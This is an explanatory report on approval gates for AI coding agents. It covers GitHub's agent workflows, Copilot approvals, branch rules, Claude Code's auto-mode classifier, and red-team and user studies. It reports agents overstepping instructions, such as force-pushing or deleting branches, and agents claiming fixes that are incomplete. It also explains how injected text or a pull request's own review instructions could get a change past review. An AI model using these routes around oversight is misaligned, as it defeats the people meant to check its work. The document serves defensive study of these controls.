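This filter doesn't have to recognise an attack. An attacker might get past a filter for suspicious wording by rephrasing the instructions, but becoming a maintainer is harder. The filter also removes honest reports. If the customer who reported the wrong invoice date has never used GitHub before, an agent set to "unapproved" wouldn't receive her issue.

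Maintainers can get around this by endorsing individual items with a label or an emoji reaction, and a maintainer's thumbs-down overrides any endorsement. But if maintainers have to endorse every new customer's issue, they are back to approving requests one at a time. They also have to judge whether a text is safe for a model to read, which is an unfamiliar task.

A trusted author can still pass on untrusted text. A colleague might paste a customer's email into an issue. Dependabot, a GitHub bot that proposes dependency updates, is on the system's built-in list of trusted bots, but it copies release notes written by outsiders into its pull requests. GitHub Next notes that comments from a maintainer's stolen account would still count as approved.

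Projects can also restrict who can start a run. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, workflows for pull requests ignore pull requests from forks by default. Forks are the separate copies of a repository that outsiders use to propose changes. A project can also ignore events from people without write access. This prevents strangers from starting the agent, but it doesn't control what the agent reads. If a maintainer starts a run on a long discussion, the agent may find a stranger's instructions in one of the comments, so a project needs both kinds of limit.

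GitHub then cleans the text that passes these checks. It converts HTML tags to plain text, removes control characters and replaces letters that only look like ordinary ones. It also removes links to domains outside a trusted list and cuts off very long texts, but none of these steps removes an instruction written in plain English.

### Sandboxes on a developer's computer

An agent on a developer's own computer can't hold back all its work until the end, because the developer wants to see edits and test results as they happen. Claude Code can instead run commands in a sandbox, and its permission mode determines how it handles other actions. In auto mode, it uses fixed rules and a second model to decide how to handle them.

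Claude Code and Agentic Workflows both combine limits on the agent with a model's judgement, but they give the model different powers. In Agentic Workflows, the detector can only remove requests from a list that the workflow's author has already restricted. In Claude Code's auto mode, if the second model approves an action, it runs immediately with any credentials the agent can reach.

If an agent on a developer's computer tries to delete branches from a shared server, and the token and the sandbox allow it, only the second model or the developer can stop it. In the comment-only workflow, the deletion would fail even if a model approved it, because the agent has no credential for deleting branches.

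Copilot cloud agent can push code to a branch without approval, but its workflow runs need approval by default, and the project's rules for merging still apply.

Developers can get closer to GitHub's design on their own computers by giving the agent a separate token with read-only access to the repository. They would then have to push the finished branch themselves, which is less work than answering a prompt for every command.

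### Dry runs

A dry run shows what a tool would do without making the changes. To set one up in Agentic Workflows, an author adds the line `staged: true` to the list of outputs. The agent then does its full analysis, but the system replaces each write with a preview on the run's summary page. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, a comment preview shows the text and where it would appear, and a pull request preview includes the title, description, branch and diff.

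A preview, like a diff, shows a finished result that the reader can study at her own pace. But she has to open the summary page to see it, and if nobody reads it, the project is protected only while writes are turned off.

The real run can differ from the preview in several ways:

- The model may answer differently. Turning staged mode off and running the workflow again produces a new comment, not the one the team read.
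- The input may differ. A workflow that handles ten ordinary issues well may still fail on one written to manipulate it.
- Some steps may never run. An author can make one output wait until another succeeds, and GitHub doesn't count a staged output as a success, so a dry run doesn't test whether the whole sequence works.
- Consequences don't appear. The preview of a label shows its name, but not the job that the label would start.
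- Some writes may be real. GitHub tells custom jobs that a run is staged, but their authors have to write the code that responds. A job without that code could send a real message during a "dry" run.

Older tools have dealt with the first of these problems. Terraform, a program that creates and changes cloud servers, can save its plan to a file and later apply exactly that plan. GitHub Issues now offers something similar for small changes. According to GitHub (2026), an agent's proposed label or closure can wait on the issue until someone accepts it, so that person sees the exact change that will take effect if they accept it.

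Plan modes for coding agents give a weaker guarantee. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code and proposes a series of steps before it edits anything. This lets a developer catch a misunderstood task early, often when it is easiest to correct. But a plan such as "update the date formatter and run the tests" doesn't specify each edit and command, so the time-zone bug could easily appear after the developer has approved a sensible plan.

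Staged mode is off by default in Agentic Workflows. The closest default to a preview is that the system opens pull requests as drafts, which leaves the main code unchanged but creates a branch and a public page. Terraform's default is more cautious, since its ordinary command for applying changes shows the plan and waits for a "yes".

### From preview to live writes

GitHub recommends starting in staged mode with a real event, reading the preview, adjusting the instructions, and repeating this until the results look right before turning staged mode off. A team can turn it off one output at a time, so it might let the workflow post comments while still only previewing pull requests.

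GitHub doesn't specify how many good previews are enough. If a team reads n previews and finds no bad ones, the true share of bad outputs could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 60 good previews, up to 5% of outputs might be bad, which is as many as 50 bad comments a month for a workflow that posts 1,000. To lower that limit to 1%, the team would have to read about 300 previews without finding a bad one.

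Whether 5% is acceptable depends on the output. Fifty unhelpful requests for more detail would annoy some customers, while 50 faulty pull requests would take reviewers days to deal with. The estimate holds only if the reader recognises every bad output and the live issues resemble those in the trial.

That second assumption fails for attacks. Perhaps nobody tried to manipulate the agent during the trial, and a public workflow that visibly responds to strangers may attract people who will. Previewing more ordinary issues wouldn't show how the agent handles manipulation. The team could add manipulated test issues, but these would cover only the tricks its members thought of. Before turning on each output, the team also has to ask what an attacker could do with it if every model in the system were fooled. The harm from a single comment is usually tolerable in a repository with nothing private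 to read.

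## Who may approve and merge: drafts, merge rules and escalation-only reviewers

A tool that can only post comments can't fix the invoice bug. For a fix, the project has to let an agent write code, and someone then has to decide whether that code becomes part of the program. On GitHub, the steps are starting the task, letting the tests run, marking the draft as ready, approving it and merging it. By default, when Copilot cloud agent writes the change, either a person or an automation starts the task, and people take the remaining steps. During 2026, GitHub added settings that let software take some of those as well.

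### What Copilot cloud agent may not do

Copilot cloud agent can push to only one branch. This is usually a new branch, but if someone mentions the agent in an existing pull request, it pushes to that pull request's branch. It also can't use Git for anything beyond a simple push. An agent under these limits could still misread "clean up old branches", but it couldn't delete any branches from the server.

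The agent's pull requests are drafts, and according to GitHub, it can't mark them as ready for review, approve them or merge them. The agent's own reports that its work is finished are unreliable. For example, if it is fixing a date bug in invoices and has no information about customers in Tokyo, it will report the bug as fixed even if their invoices are still wrong.

Approval from the person who set the task doesn't count towards the required number either, so another reviewer has to approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Otherwise a developer could get around a ban on approving her own code by having the agent write it and then approving it herself. Someone who had stolen her account could do the same. GitHub extends the rule to automations by attributing their pull requests to whoever created the automation, even though that person may not know it has run.

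A drawback of this separation is that the second reviewer may have only the issue and the diff to go by. The requester knows best what she asked for, so she is well placed to notice if the agent has done more than that. She can still read the change and refuse to mark it ready, but she isn't required to read it before marking it ready. The rule has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals, where she can mark the draft ready and merge it alone.

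Workflow runs also wait for a person to approve them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that Copilot is treated "like an outside contributor in an open source project" because a run may have access to secrets. GitHub advises the approver to look especially for changes to workflow files. Requiring approval also interrupts chains of automation, in which one automation's pull request starts a job that triggers the next automation.

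### The branch rules behind these limits

The rules for a project's main branch, not the agent's own limits, determine how many people must approve a merge. These rules can easily be weaker than the project intends. For example, a project can require that every change arrive in a pull request, but GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* notes that this doesn't mean anyone has to approve it. The number of approvals is a separate setting.

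An approval also has to apply to a particular version of the code. Suppose a reviewer approves the date fix but asks for a clearer variable name, and the developer passes the request to Copilot. The agent renames the variable and, while it is there, rewrites the time-zone handling. If the old approval still counts, the rewrite can reach the main branch unread. Projects can therefore have GitHub cancel approvals when someone pushes new code. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends this setting partly because an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation.)

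The setting also creates extra work for reviewers. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, updating the branch or merging a related pull request into the main branch can cancel an approval if the diff changes. The reviewer then has to approve a nearly identical change again, and people stop reading requests that repeat like this.

Other rules determine who approves. A project can name code owners, the people responsible for particular files, and require their approval when those files change. A newer rule requires a set number of approvals from a named team. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication. GitHub's earlier announcement, *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025), showed the rule requiring two approvals for workflow files.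 This is a good use of the rule with agents, because a small edit to a workflow file can change what runs with the project's secrets.

### How the rules loosened in 2026

On 13 March, GitHub began letting administrators remove the requirement that a person approve workflow runs. An agent that has to wait for someone to start the tests can't check its fix until that person is available. Removing the approval step is sensible in a repository whose jobs hold no secrets and can't deploy anything, because the step protects little there. But if the test job can read the customer database, removing the step lets code that nobody has read run with that access.

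The larger change is that, since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot give approvals that count. An enterprise can forbid this for all its organisations, and an organisation for all its repositories. Where they allow it, a repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. In August 2025, GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* still said that Copilot "always" left a comment and never an approval. Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* called the tool's role advisory and told developers to rely on people for final sign-off.

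GitHub says that when the option is on, Copilot's approval satisfies the rule "the same way a teammate's approval would". But Copilot's approval differs from a teammate's in several ways that affect its value.

When reviewing code, Copilot skips files that manage dependencies, such as `package.json`, as well as log files and SVG images. If the agent fixes the date bug by adding an outside library, Copilot reviews the code that calls the library but not the line that adds it. Copilot cloud agent does check new dependencies against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, but a malicious package that nobody has reported yet would pass this check. GitHub's guide doesn't specify whether Copilot withholds approval when a pull request contains files it skipped, so a cautious administrator would leave dependency files off the list of paths Copilot may approve.

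The author of a change can also influence how thoroughly Copilot reviews it. Copilot offers a "Lite" review and a more thorough "Balanced" one, which is the default. A level chosen when requesting the review and the requester's own preference both override the repository's setting. GitHub doesn't mention a minimum review level for an approval to count.

More seriously, a pull request's author can change the instructions Copilot uses to review it. Projects can give Copilot written guidance, such as which parts of the code need special care. Until July 2026, Copilot read this guidance from the branch that would receive the change. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026), it now reads the version in the pull request, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. This was reasonable while Copilot could only comment,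 because bad instructions led at worst to a bad comment. Once its approval counts toward merging, a pull request can contain both a change and the instructions for judging it.

OpenSSF warns of a similar problem with ordinary automated jobs. It rates the setting that lets workflows approve pull requests as "high" severity, because an attacker could write a workflow that approves their own change. Copilot is harder to exploit, since it examines the code and its instructions don't fully determine its answer, but in both cases the pull request's author has some control over the approver.

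File paths can help here, if administrators choose them carefully. For example, letting Copilot approve every Markdown file would let it approve changes to `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and its own instruction files, which hold the instructions for the team's agents and for Copilot itself. A team might overlook this because documentation is often written in Markdown and seems a safe place to begin with automatic approvals. The instruction files should need a person's approval.

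GitHub's guide still advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

### Can a change reach the main branch without a human decision?

Suppose a company's repository requires one approval, and its administrators turn on every setting that speeds up merging. A colleague opens an issue about the invoice dates. The table compares what happens next under GitHub's defaults and under the company's settings.

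| Step | Defaults | Every option on |
|---|---|---|
| Start the task | A person assigns the issue | An automation starts by itself |
| Run the tests | A person with write access clicks a button | The tests start at once |
| Mark the draft ready | A person | A person |
| Approve | Someone other than the requester | Copilot, if its approval counts here |
| Merge | A person | GitHub, once a person has turned on auto-merge |

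Auto-merge is a setting on a single pull request that merges it as soon as it has the required approvals and has passed the required checks. According to GitHub's *Managing auto-merge for pull requests in your repository*, a maintainer must first allow auto-merge for the repository, and then anyone with write access can turn it on for a pull request.

So a person still decides whether to mark Copilot cloud agent's draft ready and whether to turn on auto-merge. Neither decision requires reading the code, and GitHub's rules don't reserve either for a second person, so the colleague who created the automation could make both. If Copilot's approval counts, the requester and approver would then still be formally separate, but no second person would have looked at the change.

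GitHub's documentation doesn't settle whether Copilot's approval counts on pull requests by Copilot cloud agent. The guide to Copilot's reviews lists no exception for these pull requests, and since August they have received Copilot's full automatic review instead of a limited one. According to GitHub's list of the agent's risks, a person must review and merge its drafts, but the June version of that list predates the new approvals. A team could test this with a harmless change in an empty repository before relying on either answer.

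An agent that works on a developer's own computer with her credentials can open an ordinary pull request in her name, and the special rules for Copilot cloud agent don't apply. Mergify's *GitHub auto-merge when native is enough* points out that a program can turn on auto-merge through GitHub's API. If the developer's permission mode allows those commands and the repository requests Copilot's review automatically, the change can reach the main branch with no human decision about it. People chose only the settings, perhaps months earlier. According to GitHub, a Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds, so if the tests are quick, the developer may have only a minute or two to notice and intervene.

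Someone who reads a change and turns on auto-merge may also end up merging different code. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* explains that auto-merge switches off when someone without write access pushes new code. It stays on when someone with write access does, including an agent using a developer's credentials. The new code cancels the earlier approval, so under the old arrangement a colleague would have to read it before the merge. But if the project has Copilot review every push, Copilot can approve the new version, and GitHub then merges it.

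A project that wants a second person to keep reviewing each change can raise the number of required approvals from one to two when it turns on Copilot approvals. Copilot can supply only one of the two, so a person must give the other unless another bot can also approve. Requiring a named team's approval for risky files is more precise and keeps routine changes fast. GitHub says Copilot's approval counts towards the general requirement, but doesn't say it can replace a particular team's.

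### Reviewers that can object but not approve

A project can also use a model to review changes without letting it approve them. In an escalation-only gate, the model may block a change or send it to a person, but a favourable review or lack of objections never counts as approval. Someone who manipulates the model can therefore delay a good change, but still needs a person's approval to merge a bad one.

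The protection depends on that person reading as carefully as before. She may read less carefully if she has learned that the model usually flags problems. In experiments, reviewers tend to concentrate on what a model has flagged.

The table extends the earlier example, in which a model misses 30% of faulty changes, a person misses 40%, and their errors are independent. It adds the assumption that the person misses 70% if she relaxes when the model flags nothing. The table shows the share of faulty changes merged under each design, and its last column covers an attack that fools the model every time. All the rates are invented.

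| Design | Ordinary faults | Attack that always fools the model |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews alone | 40% | 40% |
| The model's approval is enough | 30% | 100% |
| The model can only object; the person stays careful | 12% | 40% |
| The model can only object; the person relaxes | 21% | 70% |

Against ordinary faults, the escalation-only gate does better than either reviewer alone, even if the person reviews less carefully because of it. Against the attack, it does much better than letting the model approve changes. But if the person reviews less carefully, 70% of the attacks succeed, compared with 40% when there is no model. The manipulated model can't approve the change itself, but it can make the person more likely to approve it.

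One remedy is to request the model's review only after the human reviewer has finished hers, so that a lack of comments from the model can't affect how she reads. By default, Copilot reviews a pull request only when asked, so this is easy to arrange. But she then spends time on simple bugs that the model would have found.

Copilot isn't quite an escalation-only reviewer, because its default review is a comment, which neither approves nor blocks a change. *Copilot code review*, a guide from one of the UK Ministry of Justice's software teams, keeps this default and tells developers that Copilot's comments don't replace the existing approval process. GitHub's option lets Copilot approve changes as well. GitHub's guides describe no matching option for Copilot to submit a "request changes" review, which human reviewers use to block a merge, so a team can't use this setting to make Copilot a reviewer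 that only blocks changes.

Other tools come closer. The threat-detection job in GitHub Agentic Workflows can stop an agent's requests but can't add any. GitHub Code Quality, a separate product, can block a merge when its fixed rules find a problem or when the tests cover too little of the code. Passing these checks doesn't replace an approval. A team can do the same with a model by running it as a required status check, an automated test that has to pass before a merge. If the project also requires approvals, a person still has to approve any change the model passes. Without that requirement, combining the model with auto-merge would in effect admit changes the model didn't block.

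Any reviewer that can block a merge needs someone who can overrule it, because a false alarm might hold up an urgent repair. Copilot may repeat comments on a later review even after people have dismissed them, so a similar tool with the power to block could stop the same good change after every push. Since August, people who close a Copilot comment can mark it as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". GitHub collects these answers to improve the product. A team that kept its own count before letting a model block merges would learn how often a block would have been a mistake.

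The power to dismiss a blocking review should also be limited. According to the newsletter Main Branch, until July 2026 anyone with write access could dismiss one in rulesets, the system that GitHub now recommends for branch rules. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators choose which people, teams and apps may do so. The older branch protection settings can also restrict who dismisses reviews. An agent working with the credentials of someone on the list could dismiss an objection to its own change, so the list should contain only accounts that agents don't use.

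### Confidence thresholds for changes to issues

An agent can also decide for itself when to call a person. In July 2026, GitHub introduced a preview of approvals for automated changes to issues. They cover labels, issue types and other fields, assignees, and closing an issue, but not code or pull requests. The agent gives a reason for each change and rates its own confidence as high, medium or low. The repository's automation level determines what happens next, according to GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*:

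- **Full control:** every change waits for a person.
- **Cautious,** the default: only high-confidence changes take effect at once.
- **Balanced:** routine, clear-cut changes take effect, and ambiguous ones wait.
- **Full automation:** every change takes effect unless the agent flags it as uncertain.

Pending changes appear as suggestions in a panel on the issue, where a person can accept or decline them individually or all at once. Maintainers can search for issues with pending suggestions. The agent's reasons for changes that have already taken effect remain available.

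This saves attention only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 50 are wrong, and rates 800 as high-confidence. At the default level, people review the other 200. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, those 200 include about ten of the errors, and the other 40 take effect without review. If the ratings are informative and only ten errors are rated high-confidence, the 200 reviewed changes include 40 errors. GitHub's documentation gives no error rates for the three ratings, so a team can't tell in advance which case is closer to its own.

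The invoice bug shows how an agent can be confident and wrong. Suppose the developers have fixed the date for London, and a customer in Tokyo now reports that her invoices show the wrong day. The agent finds the earlier issue, which has nearly the same title and a merged fix, and closes her report as a duplicate with high confidence. The missing fact about time zones caused the error and also kept the agent's confidence high. Its stated reason, that the team has already fixed the date bug, would probably convince a maintainer who looked it up.

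Manipulation can also get past the threshold, because the same model chooses both the change and the rating.

A team can measure ordinary errors by running on full control for a while and recording how many high-confidence suggestions people decline. As with previews, about 300 correct ones in a row would suggest an error rate below 1%. This works only if people check each suggestion, so changes accepted with the "accept all" button shouldn't count.

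Even full control doesn't prevent an agent from acting without approval. GitHub describes these approvals as "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because its servers don't enforce them. An agent with permission to change issues can apply a change directly instead of suggesting it. GitHub states in its documentation that changes below the threshold always wait, whatever the automation's instructions, but it wrote in its launch announcement that an automation told to apply changes directly will do so. GitHub recommends using permissions to control what an automation can do.

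The suggestions can become a firmer gate in Agentic Workflows, where the agent can't change issues directly. A workflow's author can require the agent to give its confidence and reason for each closure. If the repository is also set to full control, every closure should wait for a person, and the agent couldn't bypass the panel. At the default level, a manipulated agent could still claim high confidence and close any issue that the workflow's limits allow.

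## Experiments on approving an agent's actions, by people and by classifiers

An agent's own confidence is an unreliable guide, so a separate reviewer has to decide whether an action goes ahead. When Anthropic announced auto mode as Claude Code's new default in August 2026, it published an experiment that compared people with auto mode's classifier, the model that replaces them as reviewers, on the same dangerous commands.

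A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing harmful could run, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was looking for.

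The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

The fall in the catch rate looks like habituation, but habituation doesn't explain most of the misses, since testers also approved about 83% of the dangerous commands they saw early on. Showing fewer prompts might raise a tired reviewer's catch rate from 5% to 17%, which is still low. Some of the fall may also reflect which testers got that far, because someone who approves everything unread gets through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random.

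### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 of the commands and the testers alone blocked six. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a person and the classifier had both checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person stops six more commands than the classifier alone, a gain of about half a percentage point, but people would have to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions to catch them.

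The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed (about 5%), compared with 15% of those it caught. If the testers and the classifier made their mistakes independently, the testers should have stopped about 16 of the 116. The numbers are small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Some commands seem to have looked harmless enough that both missed them.

The table also shows what could happen if the classifier sent flagged commands to a person for approval instead of blocking them. If people responded to those prompts as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937, and the two together would stop only 137 commands, or 13%. People would probably be more careful with a rare prompt that came with a warning, but the experiment didn't test that.

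### How far the result extends

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a new default. It also chose a modest baseline for comparison, "an average user clicking through prompts". In an earlier engineering post, it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

The testers may have assumed that nothing in a test environment matters, so they had less reason than a developer would to stop a command that deletes work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also read more carefully than usual. It's hard to say which effect was stronger.

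It's also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduced. Someone who tests apps for a living may not recognise a destructive shell command even after reading it carefully.

Anthropic hasn't said how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's 89% is based on far fewer separate judgements than 1,053. The commands were also all clearly dangerous, so we can learn little from the result about overeager actions, such as deleting shared branches during a clean-up.

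### An experiment in which people caught more

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry each supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

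People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven. Answering fewer prompts therefore didn't make people stricter, although the argument for filtering prompts depends on that effect. But with only 18 actions, there was little fatigue for filtering to reduce.

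A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The group blocked only 97 of 245 such actions, or 39.6%. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This comparison is less reliable than the other because Yan later added participants to the third group alone instead of assigning them at random.

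These people may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers partly because more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, which made refusing a normal part of the task. It may also have helped that each prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount, the recipient or the data involved, whereas a shell command gives its reader much less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them, a prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files.

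Participants may also have allowed some of the "misses" on purpose. Among people who reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce the trip publicly, though nobody had asked for either. Participants seem to have judged whether an action would bother them, and many users would be glad of the phone call. A developer would likewise have to decide whether they mind an agent running an extra test.

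### The false-alarm rate

A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic's August post doesn't report a false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier.

For people, two figures can roughly substitute for a false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions that they refuse. Yan's participants who had to approve or refuse every action approved 94.1% of those the task required, so they wrongly refused about 6%. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so their false-alarm rate can't be much above 3%.

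For the classifier, Anthropic's engineering post reports false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It also gives two miss rates:

- 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.
- 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

In the earlier example of 1,000 actions a week, ten of them harmful, a classifier that caught 89% and raised false alarms on 0.4% would stop about nine harmful actions and four harmless ones. Reviewers who performed like Yan's participants would stop six harmful actions and 58 harmless ones. These rates come from quite different tests, so the comparison only illustrates how much a few percentage points in the false-alarm rate matter when nearly all actions are harmless.

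The classifier's two figures may come from different versions. The 0.4% comes from a version that ran on the model Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic changed the classifier before August and doesn't say which version blocked the 89%. A stricter version would probably catch more and raise more false alarms.

### How the classifier decides

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, although auto mode suspends any that would allow arbitrary code to run. It then allows most reads and most edits to project files, on the reasoning that version control makes those edits reviewable. The classifier checks most of the remaining actions, mainly shell commands and anything that uses the network.

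The version of the classifier described in the engineering post has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. On its own, it missed 6.6% of the real oversteps and stopped 8.5% of harmless calls. The second stage reasons about each flagged action before deciding whether to block it. Adding this stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the additional misses in order to interrupt the agent less often.

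The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so these can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which keeps an attacker's text away from it. Without this information, however, if the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it. A separate check scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspicious text.

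The hardest part is deciding what the user has authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who approves an action in conversation has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite.

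According to the same documentation, the classifier by default blocks merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving Claude's own pull request, and disabling automated checks. These defaults help prevent an agent with a developer's credentials from getting its own change merged. The engineering post also listed pushing directly to the main branch as something to block, but the current defaults allow it. A project that relies on review therefore needs branch rules that reject such a push, whatever the classifier decides.

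### When the decision returns to the user

After a block, Claude receives a reason and tries another approach, normally without interrupting the user, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

This brings the user back just after the classifier has flagged the agent's actions several times, either because it lacks some context or because the agent keeps attempting something harmful. The user has to work out which, probably after a long stretch without any prompts. Anthropic's experiment measured people who were answering a steady stream of prompts, so it doesn't show how well people would do in this situation.

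According to the engineering post, Claude Code ends the run if nobody is present to ask. In the current version, it skips the blocked action and keeps working. That suits overnight jobs better, but it gives a manipulated agent more chances to find an action that the classifier will allow.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the classifier again, including on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. Across the shared and withheld attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

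On the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had worked from. Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms also rose. The miss rates are Anthropic's own, and Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and lessons but gives no rates to check them against.

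A classifier can block a risky change when an agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops a lot of work that would never have done harm, while waiting leaves fewer chances to block.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The company wrote 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

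This result is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because almost no attacks succeeded without it either. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, which would fit two successes in 2,160 attempts (720 against each of three models). The models themselves resisted the other attacks, leaving perhaps two for the classifier to stop.

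The test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, a reviewing model in its coding agent Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and in 42 of 720 (5.83%) with the reviewer on. OpenAI had already released a new version of the reviewer when Anthropic published these figures.

All the attacks were fixed in advance, and their designers had tuned them against an older Claude model. Someone who studies auto mode itself may do better. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a researcher named Rehberger reported on 26 August that he got past auto mode with Opus 5 in three or four of five runs, depending on the setup. Five runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that zero in 720 doesn't mean the attack is impossible.

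### Ambiguous requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request covered only some of the possible targets, and the others often had similar names.

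Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted (81%). In 51 of those misses, the agent had edited a file in the project, and the classifier doesn't check such edits. These 51 misses partly reflect the test's design, which used files in the project folder to stand in for the job queue and the storage system. In an ordinary repository, such an edit would appear in the diff and could wait for review.

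Counting only the actions it judged, which is a fairer measure, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unsafe actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). Anthropic uses deleting branches as its example of what auto mode should block, but 17 of 22 unsafe actions of this kind got through. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these results with Anthropic's 17%, since they chose cases close to the limit of what the user had authorised. They also tested the April version of the classifier. Still, the results suggest that the classifier is much better at recognising a plainly destructive command than at working out which branches are the user's to delete. People might do better at the second task, since a developer knows what she meant, but no one has yet tested people and the classifier on the same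 ambiguous requests.

### Showing the effects instead of the command

As with the request to run a setup script, the text of `make clean` doesn't show what the command will do. It might delete temporary files in one repository and the source code in another.

*Shall We Approve?* tested this with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same agent with no approval step, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. The researchers ran the classifier on an OpenAI model, so these aren't results for the product Anthropic ships. But a better model wouldn't remove the problem, because the classifier receives the same text for a dangerous task and its safe twin.

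A stricter reviewer doesn't solve the problem either. One that read the whole conversation cut the harm rate to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the matched safe cases.

The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no internet access. Caper then gives the reviewing model a short report of the files that changed and the connections the command tried to make. If the model objects, the system restores the workspace. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. In one task, the report showed a database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes during a supposed update, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and completed the update without losing data.

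The trial run added about half a second to each allowed command. It can't show what a command would do with a working connection to a live system, and a malicious tool might detect the isolation and delay its harmful actions. The tests didn't include an attacker who tried this, and they didn't include people. A developer who approves `make clean` out of habit might well stop if the prompt showed that the command would delete her source files.

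## Experiments on finding faults in code changes

A diff gives reviewers more information than a permission prompt does. Even so, reviewers in controlled experiments have missed about half of the ordinary faults that researchers planted in code, and a much larger share of some types of security fault.

### Reviewers without help

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. The reviewers, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, didn't know the study was about security.

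Eighty participants saw code that put a user's text directly into a database query, so an attacker could write text that changed what the query did. This flaw, SQL injection, is a textbook example. The other 66 saw code that accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a user could exploit.

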